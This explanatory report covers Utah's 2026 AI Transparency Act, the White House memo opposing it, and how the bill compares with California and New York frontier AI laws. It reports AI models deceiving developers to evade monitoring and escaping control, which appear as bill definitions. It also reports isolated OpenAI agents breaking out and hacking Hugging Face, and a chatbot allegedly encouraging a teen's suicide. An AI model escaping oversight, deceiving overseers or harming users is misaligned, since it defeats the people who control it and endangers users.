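# The White House's opposition to Utah's HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act (2026)

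## What happened, and who was involved?

House Bill 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, was a bill in the 2026 session of the Utah Legislature. It would have required the largest AI developers to publish plans for protecting the public and children from the dangers of their systems. Its sponsor, Representative Doug Fiefia, is a Republican, as are Utah's governor and most members of both legislative chambers. On February 12, 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs issued a one-sentence memo saying it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and calling the bill "unfixable". The news site Axios first reported the memo on February 15, in *Scoop*. The House had already postponed debate on the bill on February 5, and it never took a final vote. On March 6, the last day of the session, the House filed HB 286 with the bills that had not passed, according to the legislative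 tracker BillTrack50 (2026).

The bill never left the House. PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), a third-party copy of the legislature's record, lists no Senate action. Some later accounts, including Broadband Breakfast's profile of Fiefia, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), wrongly report that the bill died in the Senate. The mistake is easy to make because the memo went to the Senate's majority leader.

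### How the White House can stop a state bill

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so courts set aside a state's rule if Congress has forbidden states to regulate the subject or has passed a statute that the rule contradicts. A president's executive order can direct federal agencies, but it cannot by itself cancel a state's statute or forbid a legislature to pass one. President Trump's order of December 11, 2025 on state AI laws worked within that limit. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), Trump told White House advisers to work with Congress on a law that would preempt state AI laws. He also told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. A week before he signed the order, Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) said that a draft relying on lawsuits and conditions on federal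 grants would have "far less teeth than legislation".

As of February 2026, Congress had not passed a law preempting state AI laws, so no such statute blocked HB 286. But a bill is much easier to stop than an enacted law. In a 45-day session, a Utah bill has to get through committee and a floor vote in each chamber, and then past the governor. Whoever controls the calendar can let it lapse by not bringing it up. Utah legislators often do this by "circling" a bill, which postpones floor consideration without a vote for or against it, so nobody has to go on record as an opponent.

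Outsiders who want to stop a bill therefore need to persuade or worry only a few people. Money, party loyalty and uncertainty can all sway them. Pluribus News' *AI legislation falters as White House applies pressure* reports that Virginia's Democratic majority tabled or killed more than a dozen AI bills in 2026, partly for fear of losing federal broadband funds. In Utah, Melissa McKay, policy director of the advocacy group Child First Policy Center, told Axios on March 6 that the memo had "created enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom" HB 286 (*White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, 2026). This is the view of an advocate whose side lost, but it describes one way a memo with no legal force could have an effect.

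The office that issued the memo is the White House's liaison with governors, state legislators, mayors and other officials outside the federal government. It passes on the president's positions and hears requests, but has no authority over a state legislature. The memo, the White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), has no addressee or signature, and its only stated reason for opposing the bill is that the bill "goes against the Administration's AI Agenda".

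### Utah's AI policy before 2026

Utah had already begun regulating AI in 2024, when the legislature passed SB 149. The law requires companies to disclose when people are dealing with generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images or speech. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* describes SB 149 as the first state law specifically on generative AI.

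The same act created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs what Utah calls a learning laboratory. A company can test a new product under terms it has agreed with the state. The state gives the company some protection from liability and observes the test, and the office then advises legislators on whether the product needs its own rules. Therapy chatbots went through this process, and in 2025 the legislature limited the use of chatbots in mental health treatment. The office was still working this way in September 2026, when *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (Banta, 2026) described its testing program. Under HB 286, developers would have reported safety incidents to the same office.

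Utah's Republican leaders thought a state could regulate the uses of AI but should leave the development of AI models alone. Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore told Deseret News (2026) in January that the state's position had always been "a super light touch on the technology and the development of AI". He worried that HB 286 would influence how companies build future models. Fiefia told a House committee a few days later that the bill "doesn't touch development".

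Both were partly right. The bill set no technical standard and did not require state approval. But a developer would have had to follow its plan as well as publish it, and the plan had to cover risks from models the company was using only internally. It is hard to describe that last requirement as regulating a consumer product.

### The 2025 attempts in Congress

Congress twice came close to limiting state AI laws. In May 2025 the US House passed Trump's budget package, the "One Big Beautiful Bill", which included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Senators replaced the ban with a requirement that states pause enforcement of their AI laws to receive a share of $500 million in AI infrastructure grants. The change mattered because the Senate was using a budget process that excludes nonbudgetary provisions. KSL's *Some Utah GOP lawmakers push back against federal pause on AI laws* noted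 that the practical effect was likely to be much the same.

Supporters argued that companies could not build quickly under fifty sets of rules, and that delay would help China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a single national standard was "required to stay ahead of our adversaries".

Utah's legislators objected as early as June 2025, when House leaders and 62 of the legislature's 104 members sent Utah's congressional delegation a letter written by Fiefia. Both Democrats and Republicans signed it, including House Speaker Mike Schultz. They wrote that a blanket moratorium would "undermine state sovereignty" and freeze work that states were doing with industry, according to FOX 13 News' *Utah lawmakers break with Trump, oppose AI moratorium in 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

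The signers wanted different things. Fiefia made a states' rights argument and told Deseret News (2025) that "the federal government should not overreach". Cullimore, the Senate majority leader, also signed, but he objected to how the moratorium was drafted. He thought it was so broad that it would cover Utah's consumer laws as well as "foundational regulation", his term for rules on the kind of technology companies may develop. He said federal conditions aimed only at foundational regulation would be appropriate. That was eight months before the memo reached him, and by January 2026 he suspected that HB 286 was foundational regulation.

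The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to strip the moratorium from the tax bill, even though the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks had supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who worried about its effect on state laws protecting children online, had negotiated a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz of Texas that would have cut the pause to five years and exempted certain laws. That deal collapsed during the all-night voting session, and Blackburn joined the senators who moved to strip the provision, according to *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* on the legal blog Inside Privacy.

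A second attempt ended in early December 2025, when Republican leaders in the US House left preemption out of the annual defense policy bill. Majority Leader Steve Scalise said that bill was not the "best place" for it. Trump signed his executive order the following week.

Reactions in Utah split along the same lines as in June. In *What Utah leaders say about Trump's preemption on AI state regulations* (Cabrera, 2025), Fiefia called the order overreach and insisted that only Congress could set a national standard. Cullimore disliked executive orders that act as legislation, but he thought Trump had California, Colorado and New York in mind. By late January, Utah's Senate leaders were saying that the White House had "backed away" from suing over the state's approach, so they had some reason to think Utah was not a target.

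### The officials

Cullimore, a Republican from Sandy, had sponsored most of Utah's AI legislation, and other legislators looked to him on the subject. That makes him a natural recipient for a message about HB 286, even though he was in the Senate and the bill was in the House. Michael McKell, also a Republican, was the bill's Senate sponsor and would have presented it there if the House had passed it.

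Two Republican leaders mattered most in the House. Casey Snider, the majority leader, made the motion to circle the bill. Schultz, the speaker, had signed the 2025 letter against the moratorium, but after the memo he told reporters he could understand the administration's concerns (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*).

Governor Spencer Cox, also a Republican, had no formal role because the bill never reached his desk. In 2025, he had agreed that a "hodgepodge" of state laws could make the country lose its lead in AI, but he also wanted Congress to leave room for Utah's kind of regulation. Shortly before Trump signed the December order, Cox proposed an alternative order "focused on human flourishing", in which states would help protect children.

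The best-known figure in Washington was David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor who persistently criticized what he called a patchwork of state AI rules. Accounts of the episode give him different titles, partly because his job changed. Trump appointed him in December 2024 as "AI and crypto czar", an informal name for the president's lead adviser on both subjects, and he held that post when the memo went out. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026), published the same month as the memo, calls him chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts.

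On March 26, about three weeks after HB 286 lapsed, Sacks stepped down as AI czar. He had been a special government employee, limited to 130 days of work in twelve months, and he told an interviewer that his time was up, Bose reported for Reuters. He stayed on as co-chair of the council. In September, the CBS News article *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still called him the "top Trump adviser on AI". Trump then named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the new AI czar (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*).

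Sacks's personal role in the memo is less clear than his prominence suggests. No individual's name appears on the document, and Axios did not identify the White House official who had been urging Fiefia to drop the bill. Advocates in Utah nonetheless put up billboards attacking Sacks over the memo.

### Why Fiefia wrote the bill

Fiefia, the son of Tongan immigrants, worked at Google and the software company Workday before he entered the Utah House in January 2025, representing Herriman and neighboring suburbs of Salt Lake City. In his first session he passed the Utah Digital Choice Act, which requires social media companies to let users take their data, including their network of contacts, to a rival service. He also co-chairs a national AI policy task force of younger state lawmakers. He did not present HB 286 as a challenge to Trump, saying in January, "We want to work with the administration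 and not fight it."

In public, Fiefia repeatedly cited the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in 2025. Raine had begun using ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for help with homework, and later talked with it about his mental health. His family sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him to harm himself and eventually to take his life. Fiefia put it more strongly at the committee hearing on January 27. "This was preventable," he said, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children* (2026), and he blamed OpenAI for rushing out a new model to keep up with a competitor.

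During the floor debate he said that the company "didn't follow their own safety protocols", which helps explain the remedy. If that is the problem, the state does not need to invent a standard. It can require each company to write down, publish and follow its own safety procedures, so that skipping a step to beat competitors has legal consequences. The press release reproduced in Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* made the same argument more generally, saying that most AI companies had promised to write safety plans but that Utah law did not require them to.

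The Raine case explains only part of the bill. HB 286 also covered larger-scale disasters, such as AI helping someone make weapons that could kill dozens of people, and no chatbot lawsuit prompted those provisions. A more likely source is the Secure AI Project, a San Francisco group that works on severe risks from advanced AI. According to TechBuzz News (2026), the group helped shape the bill.

Kevin Frazier, a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute, a Utah think tank, thought Fiefia was blaming AI for much deeper mental health problems among young people, and legislating from "speculative fears" and the experience of a few unrepresentative users. One death, however terrible, does not show how often chatbots do such harm. That would be a strong objection to banning chatbots for teenagers, but it is a weaker one to requiring companies to report incidents, since without reports nobody outside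 the companies can tell how unrepresentative those users are.

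## What would HB 286 have required?

HB 286 would have applied to any company that had used, or had started to use, at least 10^26 computing operations to train a general-purpose AI model. An operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as adding two numbers. The bill called such a company a frontier developer and its model a frontier model. The first substitute, which the House committee adopted on January 27, counted later training as well as the original run, so a company could reach the threshold by further training a model that had started below it. Universities would have been exempt to the extent that they used frontier models only for academic research.

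### Which companies had which duties

Most of the duties would have applied only to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. All revenue counted, so a carmaker that trained a frontier model would have qualified if it had sold $500 million worth of cars that year.

The rules on children would have covered a large frontier developer only if it also ran a "covered chatbot", which is a service that gives humanlike answers in conversation, has at least one million monthly active users and is foreseeably likely to attract minors. The text did not require any of those users to live in Utah. The rules would have applied however powerful the model behind the chatbot was, even if it was a small one.

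HB 286 would have placed no duties on a company that had never trained a frontier model, even if the company built a companion chatbot on another developer's model and attracted ten million teenagers. That developer would not have had to plan for those teenagers either, because the bill's definition of child safety risk covers only chatbots that the developer operates itself.

The gap is odd in a bill that its sponsor presented largely as child protection. Andrew Wood of TechNet, a network of technology executives, told the House committee that the bill "improperly conflates" child safety with technical rules for frontier models, Utah News Dispatch reported. Wood opposed the bill, but he had a point about the threshold. The computing power behind a model is a rough guide to whether it could help somebody build a weapon, but a poor one to how a chatbot will respond to a depressed 14-year-old.

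Most of HB 286's rules would have applied only to large frontier developers, but its bans on misleading statements about risk and on retaliating against whistleblowers would have covered every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. TechBuzz News left out these two exceptions when it reported that the bill applied only to large frontier developers.

| Duty | Who had it | Penalty or remedy in the bill |
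|---|---|---|
| Not to mislead the public about covered risks | Every frontier developer | Civil penalty, for large developers only |
| Not to retaliate against whistleblowers | Every frontier developer | Lawsuit by the employee |
| Public safety plan and risk summaries for frontier models | Large frontier developers | Civil penalty |
| Incident reports and quarterly reports on internal use | Large frontier developers | Civil penalty |
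| Anonymous internal channel for employees' concerns | Large frontier developers | None |
| Child protection plan and risk summaries for chatbots | Large frontier developers with a covered chatbot | Civil penalty |

### The public safety plan

The public safety plan would have covered catastrophic risk, which the bill defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. A fall in share prices did not count as damage.

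The model also had to contribute to the harm in one of three ways: by helping someone create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The bill excluded information that people could already find in much the same form without AI, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm involving other software if the model had not materially contributed to it.

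A large frontier developer had to publish a plan on its website describing "in detail" how it:

1. incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices;
2. sets and assesses thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. reduces the risks it finds;
4. reviews those risks and its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
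5. uses third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updates the plan, and decides when it has changed a model enough to require new disclosures;
7. protects the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone who wants to copy it needs) from theft or tampering;
8. identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
9. makes sure, through its internal governance, that its staff carry all this out;
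10. assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

The bill listed subjects for the plan to cover but left the content to the developer. For example, it did not say how dangerous a model had to be before the developer held it back. The item on third parties was written as if the developer would use some, but the bill imposed no separate duty to hire an outside evaluator and set no minimum amount of outside testing.

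Companies could also have changed their plans. After a material change, a company would have had 30 days to publish the new plan and a justification. A company in a hurry could therefore have shortened its testing period, released a model, and explained the change a few weeks later. Having to explain it publicly might have discouraged some companies, but the 30-day window was still a weakness in a bill that Fiefia had justified by pointing to a rushed release.

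### The child protection plan

HB 286 would have required a large frontier developer with a covered chatbot to have a second plan, for risks to users under 18. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, by Botero and Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists this requirement among Utah's additions to the California and New York model.

Lawyers usually judge harmful behavior partly by intent, which is hard to determine for a chatbot. HB 286 therefore used a human comparison. A chatbot's behavior counted if a person who said the same things to a child would be considered to have intentionally or recklessly caused death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. The bill set no minimum number of victims.

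The child protection plan had to cover standards, risk assessment, safeguards, third parties, updates, incident response and internal governance. Most of these elements match the public safety plan, but the child protection plan did not have to cover cybersecurity or internal use, which makes sense for a document about children. It also did not have to say how the company took risks to children into account when deciding whether to release a model, which is harder to understand given the Raine case. The same 30-day rule applied to changes in the plan.

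The bill's definition of a child safety *risk*, which the plan had to address, mentions death or injury "as a result of self-harm", but its definition of a child safety *incident*, which the company had to report, does not. Courts sometimes treat such a difference as deliberate, so a company could have argued that it did not have to report a suicide. It would probably have lost, because a chatbot that drives a child to suicide has almost certainly also caused severe emotional distress, which the company would have had to report, but a simple amendment could have removed the doubt.

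### Risk summaries, false statements and redactions

Before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, a large frontier developer had to publish summaries of four things:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which third parties took part;
- anything else it had done to carry out its plan for that model.

A company would have had to publish the equivalent information about child safety before putting a new or substantially modified model into a covered chatbot. Giving outsiders a frontier model mainly to test or help develop it would not have counted as a release. Each company's plan would have explained how it decided that a modification was substantial, so companies would largely have set that threshold themselves.

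The bill would have banned materially false or misleading statements about "covered risks", meaning catastrophic risks and risks to children. The ban also covered omissions, so a company could have violated it by publishing only its reassuring test results. Large frontier developers would also have been barred from misleading anyone about whether they were following their plans. The bill made an exception for statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest forecast that turned out wrong would usually have been allowed.

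Under the bill, companies could redact parts of what they published where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They had to describe what kind of information they had removed and why, as far as they could without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy did not have to approve redactions, and the bill gave it no express right to see the redacted text. The attorney general could presumably have asked for the full version in a lawsuit, which may be why companies had to keep it.

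### Reports to the state

Large frontier developers had 15 days from discovering a safety incident to report it to the office. Utah News Dispatch described this as a duty to report incidents affecting Utah children, but the text does not confine it to Utah or to children. It covered child safety incidents and also "critical safety incidents", which were:

- someone getting unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or the weights leaking;
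- an actual catastrophe of the kind the public safety plan was meant to prevent;
- a loss of control over a frontier model that injured or killed someone, or that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk;
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

If a critical safety incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the bill also required the company to tell the police or another public safety agency within 24 hours. This deadline did not apply to child safety incidents. For example, if a company found that its chatbot had pushed a child to self-harm and might do so again, it would have had 15 days to report this and would not have had to call the police, unless the case also involved something like a loss of control.

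Every three months, or on another schedule the office agreed to, a large frontier developer would have had to send the office a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. An AI company may use a model to write code or do research for months before selling it, and the public has no way of knowing what the model can do during that time. The summaries would have given Utah some idea of what these models could do.

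Most of this information would have stayed with the government. The office could have shared reports with the legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government, and companies could have qualified for confidential treatment under Utah's public-records law. The public would have gotten anonymized, aggregated information in an annual report to a legislative committee, starting by November 1, 2027. That report could have shown roughly how often companies reported harm to children, but not which chatbots were responsible.

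The office could also have made rules allowing the public to report incidents, and set up alternative procedures for companies if the federal government adopted equivalent or stricter reporting requirements. The provision on federal requirements concerned reporting, left the decision to a state office, and would not have let a company drop its plans because it was following a federal law. It was narrower than Model Republic, a Substack newsletter sympathetic to the bill, suggested when it wrote in *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* that HB 286 "explicitly paves the way for a federal AI framework".

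### Penalties and whistleblowers

Only the attorney general, acting on behalf of the office, could sue for a civil penalty. The maximum was $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The bill did not say what counted as one violation, so if a company went six months without a plan, a court would have had to decide whether that was one violation or many. That decision could have made the difference between a minor expense and a serious one. The penalty section did not expressly allow the attorney general to stop a company from releasing a model.

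HB 286 would have let employees sue a frontier developer that punished them for whistleblowing, but it would not have let parents or chatbot users sue. In the Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), Justin Haskins of the Heartland Institute defended the bill partly on the ground that it did not "hand trial lawyers a private right of action" (a right for private people to sue), which is accurate except for the whistleblower provision.

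HB 286 would have protected employees who wrote to the state office if they reasonably believed that there was a specific and substantial threat to public health or safety or to a child's health or safety, or that the company had violated the bill's safety and transparency rules. It would also have protected employees who helped with a resulting investigation or raised concerns through the company's own reporting process. It would not have protected employees who went to a newspaper or who knowingly or recklessly made a false report.

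HB 286 would have barred the employer from firing, threatening, harassing or otherwise discriminating against a protected employee. An employee who sued would have had to show that the employer had more likely than not acted in response to the report. A court could have ordered the company to reinstate the employee with the same seniority and to pay damages, legal costs and twice the lost wages with interest. The employee would have had two years to sue after learning the relevant facts, and no more than four years after the retaliation. If the lawsuit had no reasonable basis, the court could have made the employee pay the company's legal fees. That risk might have discouraged some employees with weak cases from suing, and perhaps a few with good ones.

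Large frontier developers would also have had to let employees report concerns anonymously within the company. They would have had to update the reporting employee monthly and tell officers and directors about the reports at least quarterly, leaving out any officer or director the employee had accused. The bill set no penalty for violating these requirements, because its civil penalty covered only the first part of the bill and the whistleblower rules were in the second. An employee could not have won a lawsuit merely because the company had no reporting channel, since the bill required proof of retaliation.

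The bill would also have barred frontier developers from making employees sign agreements that would stop them from reporting. But an employee who signed one, reported nothing and kept the job would have had no grounds to sue.

### Two invented companies

Larch, a hypothetical company, had revenue of $2 billion last year, has trained a frontier model, and runs a chatbot with four million monthly users, many of them teenagers. It is over all three thresholds, so every duty in the bill would have applied to it. Larch would have needed both plans on its website by May 6, 2026, when the bill was to take effect, because the text has no grace period.

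Larch's public safety plan promises two weeks of outside testing before each release. In September, Larch hears that a competitor is about to launch a new model, so it cuts the testing to one week and releases its own model first. Breaking its own plan violates the bill, and the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million. If Larch's published summary also says that the testing took two weeks, that is a false statement about following its plan, which could cost up to another $3 million if a court treats it as a later violation. The total of $4 million is 0.2% of Larch's annual revenue, and getting to market before a competitor could easily be worth more.

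On October 1, Larch's staff discover that the chatbot encouraged a 15-year-old boy to hurt himself, and that he did. Larch has until October 16 to tell the office. The boy's parents cannot sue under HB 286, but the bill does not affect any right they have to sue under other laws.

Tern, a hypothetical company with $100 million in revenue, has used investors' money to train a frontier model, and its chatbot has four million users. Because its revenue is below the $500 million threshold, Tern would not need either plan or have to publish risk summaries or report incidents, even if its chatbot harmed a child in the same way Larch's did. If a company with $400 million in revenue bought Tern, their combined revenue would make Tern a large frontier developer.

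The bill would still prohibit Tern from misleading the public about its risks. Tern would violate it by announcing that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon when its own tests showed that it could. But the penalty clause names only large frontier developers, so Tern would not face a civil penalty under the bill. The attorney general would have to use another law, such as one against deceptive business practices. The clause is the same in both versions of the bill, and it is unclear whether the drafters meant to spare small companies or overlooked the problem.

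Tern's employees would be better off than the public. If Tern fired an engineer for sending the test results to the office, the engineer could sue for reinstatement and double back pay, as an engineer at Larch could.

### What the bill left to the companies

HB 286 did not require a license to develop AI or state approval to release a model, and it set no safety standard for models. The office could not reject a plan for being too weak. Fiefia accurately told the committee that the bill contained "no content mandates, no government pre-approval, no micromanaging algorithms".

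He also said he had already removed provisions that would have mandated a third-party audit and created standards for safety protocols. Neither appears in the version he introduced, so he seems to have cut them from an earlier draft. An audit would have given the state an independent check on whether companies were keeping their promises. Without one, the attorney general would have had to rely on the companies' own reports, whistleblowers and the press.

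The bill still went beyond disclosure because it would have required companies to follow their plans. A company that skipped safety tests promised in its plan would have violated HB 286 even if it admitted skipping them, whereas a pure disclosure law would have required only the admission.

Companies may promise less when their promises are binding. A lawyer at Larch would probably advise replacing "two weeks of outside testing" with "outside testing as appropriate". The attorney general could argue that such a plan did not describe the company's practices "in detail", but the bill gave courts few standards for judging that. Many companies had already published voluntary safety commitments, which might have discouraged them from promising less. If a company had weakened its commitments once they became enforceable, its critics could have seen the change, including legislators who could pass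 a stricter law the following year. It is hard to guess how much this would have deterred companies.

### The two versions and their cost

The committee voted 8–0, with two members absent, to replace the introduced bill with the first substitute, according to the Utah Legislature's *Minutes of the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2026). The substitute changed very little and kept the definitions, thresholds, duties, deadlines and maximum penalties in the Utah Legislature's text of the introduced version, dated January 19.

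The substitute's main change was to create an "AI Transparency Enforcement Restricted Account" to hold penalties and settlements, along with any money the legislature chose to add. With the legislature's approval, the attorney general's office could spend the money on investigations, lawsuits, expert witnesses and equipment. The substitute also corrected the name of the bill's first part in the whistleblower rules.

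The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note H.B. 286* (2026) estimates that the introduced version of the bill would have cost the Department of Commerce $54,800 up front and $208,000 a year after that. Any penalties would have gone to the state's General Fund, but the legislature's analysts did not assume there would be any.

The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note 1st Sub. H.B. 286 (Buff)* (2026) gives quite different figures for the substitute. It is dated February 4, the day before the House circled the bill. The one-time cost was the same, but the department's annual cost fell to $105,000. The attorney general's office would have spent another $122,700 a year from the new account, bringing the annual total to $227,700, slightly more than before. This time the analysts assumed that one company a year would commit a first violation and pay the full $1 million, giving the state a projected net gain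 of $772,300 a year.

That surplus depended on the state catching a company every year, winning the maximum penalty and collecting it promptly. If every company obeyed the law, the account would have stayed empty unless the legislature put money into it. The state would also have had to pay for its first investigation before it collected any penalties. $227,700 a year is not much for overseeing some of the richest companies in the world, although it might have been enough to read their reports and notice when one was missing.

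## How did the bill differ from the California and New York laws?

Most of HB 286's rules on catastrophic risk came from SB 53, a California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and that took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same model and takes effect on January 1, 2027. All three apply to the same few companies and require nearly the same safety plan. Utah's bill differed mainly because it also had rules about children.

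The wording is probably similar because the Secure AI Project was involved with both bills. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an official analysis of SB 53, lists the group as one of three behind that bill. The Utah Legislature's minutes show that its policy director, Scott Wisor, helped Fiefia present HB 286 to the House committee.

SB 53 was already a compromise. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which required a "kill switch", a way to shut a model down completely. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, found that newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York all left out this requirement.

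New York also moved toward a milder law. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, three weeks after HB 286 lapsed, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Descriptions of the law from before the amendment can therefore be out of date.

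The final texts, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), compare with HB 286 as follows:

| | HB 286 (Utah, never passed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations; most duties start at $500 million in revenue | Almost identical thresholds, but more duties for smaller developers | Same as California, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
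| Catastrophe | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same, but help with weapons counts only if "expert-level" | Same as California |
| Plans | Public safety plan and child protection plan | Safety plan, with a yearly review | Same as California |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Same as Utah | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk |
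| Reports on internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Same as Utah |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation | Same as Utah, plus $1,000 a day for failing to file a company disclosure |
| Whistleblower protection | All employees of frontier developers | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | None in this law |
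| Enforcing office | Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy; attorney general sues | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general sues | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general sues |
| Deference to federal rules | State could set alternative procedures for incident reports | Companies may follow federal incident rules the state has approved | Same as California, with copies to the state |

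### Children and chatbots

SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal only with catastrophic risk, for which the threshold is 50 deaths or serious injuries. Neither law requires a company to plan for or report a case in which a chatbot encourages one teenager to kill himself. Fiefia told the House committee that the child protection plan was the more restrictive part of his bill and that other states did not require one, Utah News Dispatch reported.

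He was right about the two frontier laws, but California addresses some of the same issues in a separate law, SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025. It applies to anyone who offers a "companion chatbot" to users in California, according to O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025). Operators must publish a protocol for keeping suicidal content away from users. When they know that a user is a minor, they must also give extra notices and limit sexually explicit material, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Regulations Approved by California Gov. Newsom* (2025).

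SB 243 reaches companies that HB 286 would have missed, such as a startup that builds a companion chatbot on another developer's model. It also lets people sue over violations that harm them. But HB 286 would have covered any widely used chatbot likely to attract minors, including one sold as a homework helper. It would also have required risk assessments and reports of serious incidents.

California has since gone further. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots away from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. DLA Piper (2025) reported that he thought the bill might amount to a ban and promised to build on SB 243 in 2026. On September 10, 2026, he signed a set of child-safety bills that included limits on chatbot sessions, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots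 and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. HB 286 would have let companies decide whether to adopt such restrictions.

A separate New York law, Article 47 of the General Business Law, in force since November 2025, requires AI companions to have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

California and New York address child safety and frontier-model safety in separate laws, as TechNet wanted Utah to do. But this gives companies more laws to follow, so it is not obviously better for anyone worried about a patchwork of state laws.

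### One stolen model

Suppose HB 286 had become law. On February 1, 2027, Larch, a fictional company with $2 billion in revenue, discovers that an intruder has copied the weights of its newest frontier model. The intruder can now run the model without Larch's safeguards but has not yet harmed anyone.

In Utah, Larch has until February 16 to tell the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy about the theft. If the theft creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, Larch also has 24 hours to tell the police or another safety agency. Failing to report could cost it up to $1 million, or up to $3 million if this is not its first violation.

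SB 53 and the RAISE Act count a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and the 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents. Neither law therefore requires Larch to tell anyone about the theft, even if it has good reason to think that the thieves are about to attack a hospital.

Both laws make companies publish how they protect unreleased weights, but oddly, neither makes them report when that protection fails. Larch would break both laws if it falsely announced that its weights were safe, but not if it said nothing. Other laws might still apply. For example, if Larch's shares trade publicly, federal securities rules might require it to tell investors about the failure.

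At noon on March 1, Larch learns that the thieves have used the model to disable a hospital's computers and that a patient has died. It now has to report the incident in New York by noon on March 4 and in California by March 16. If more people are in imminent danger, both states give it 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. Failing to report could cost Larch up to $1 million in each state for a first violation. But Larch might never find out that the thieves used its model, in which case it would have nothing to report. Even if it does, officials outside Utah have lost a month in which they could have warned hospitals.

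The rule in HB 286 had a precedent in New York. The RAISE Act, as Hochul first signed it, covered unauthorized access to model weights without requiring an injury and set a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. New York added the injury requirement when it amended the law to match California's.

HB 286 also had a stricter rule for reporting a loss of control of a model. In California and New York, a company has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. HB 286 would also have required a report if the event showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

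An incident in July 2026 shows why this difference could matter. OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, gained access to the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most of them were instances of an unreleased research model (Narayan, 2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*). As far as is known, they did not injure anyone, so under California's definition, OpenAI's duty to report would probably depend on whether the agents had deceived it to get around its controls. Under Utah's definition, OpenAI would have had to report the incident if it had lost control of the agents in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Whether it had is open to argument, but that question is closer to what the public would want to know.

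### Employees and smaller developers

Model Republic described HB 286's whistleblower protections as broader than California's, which is true of the people they would have covered. SB 53's special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. HB 286 would also have protected a salesperson who came across a hidden test result, whereas in California that salesperson would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

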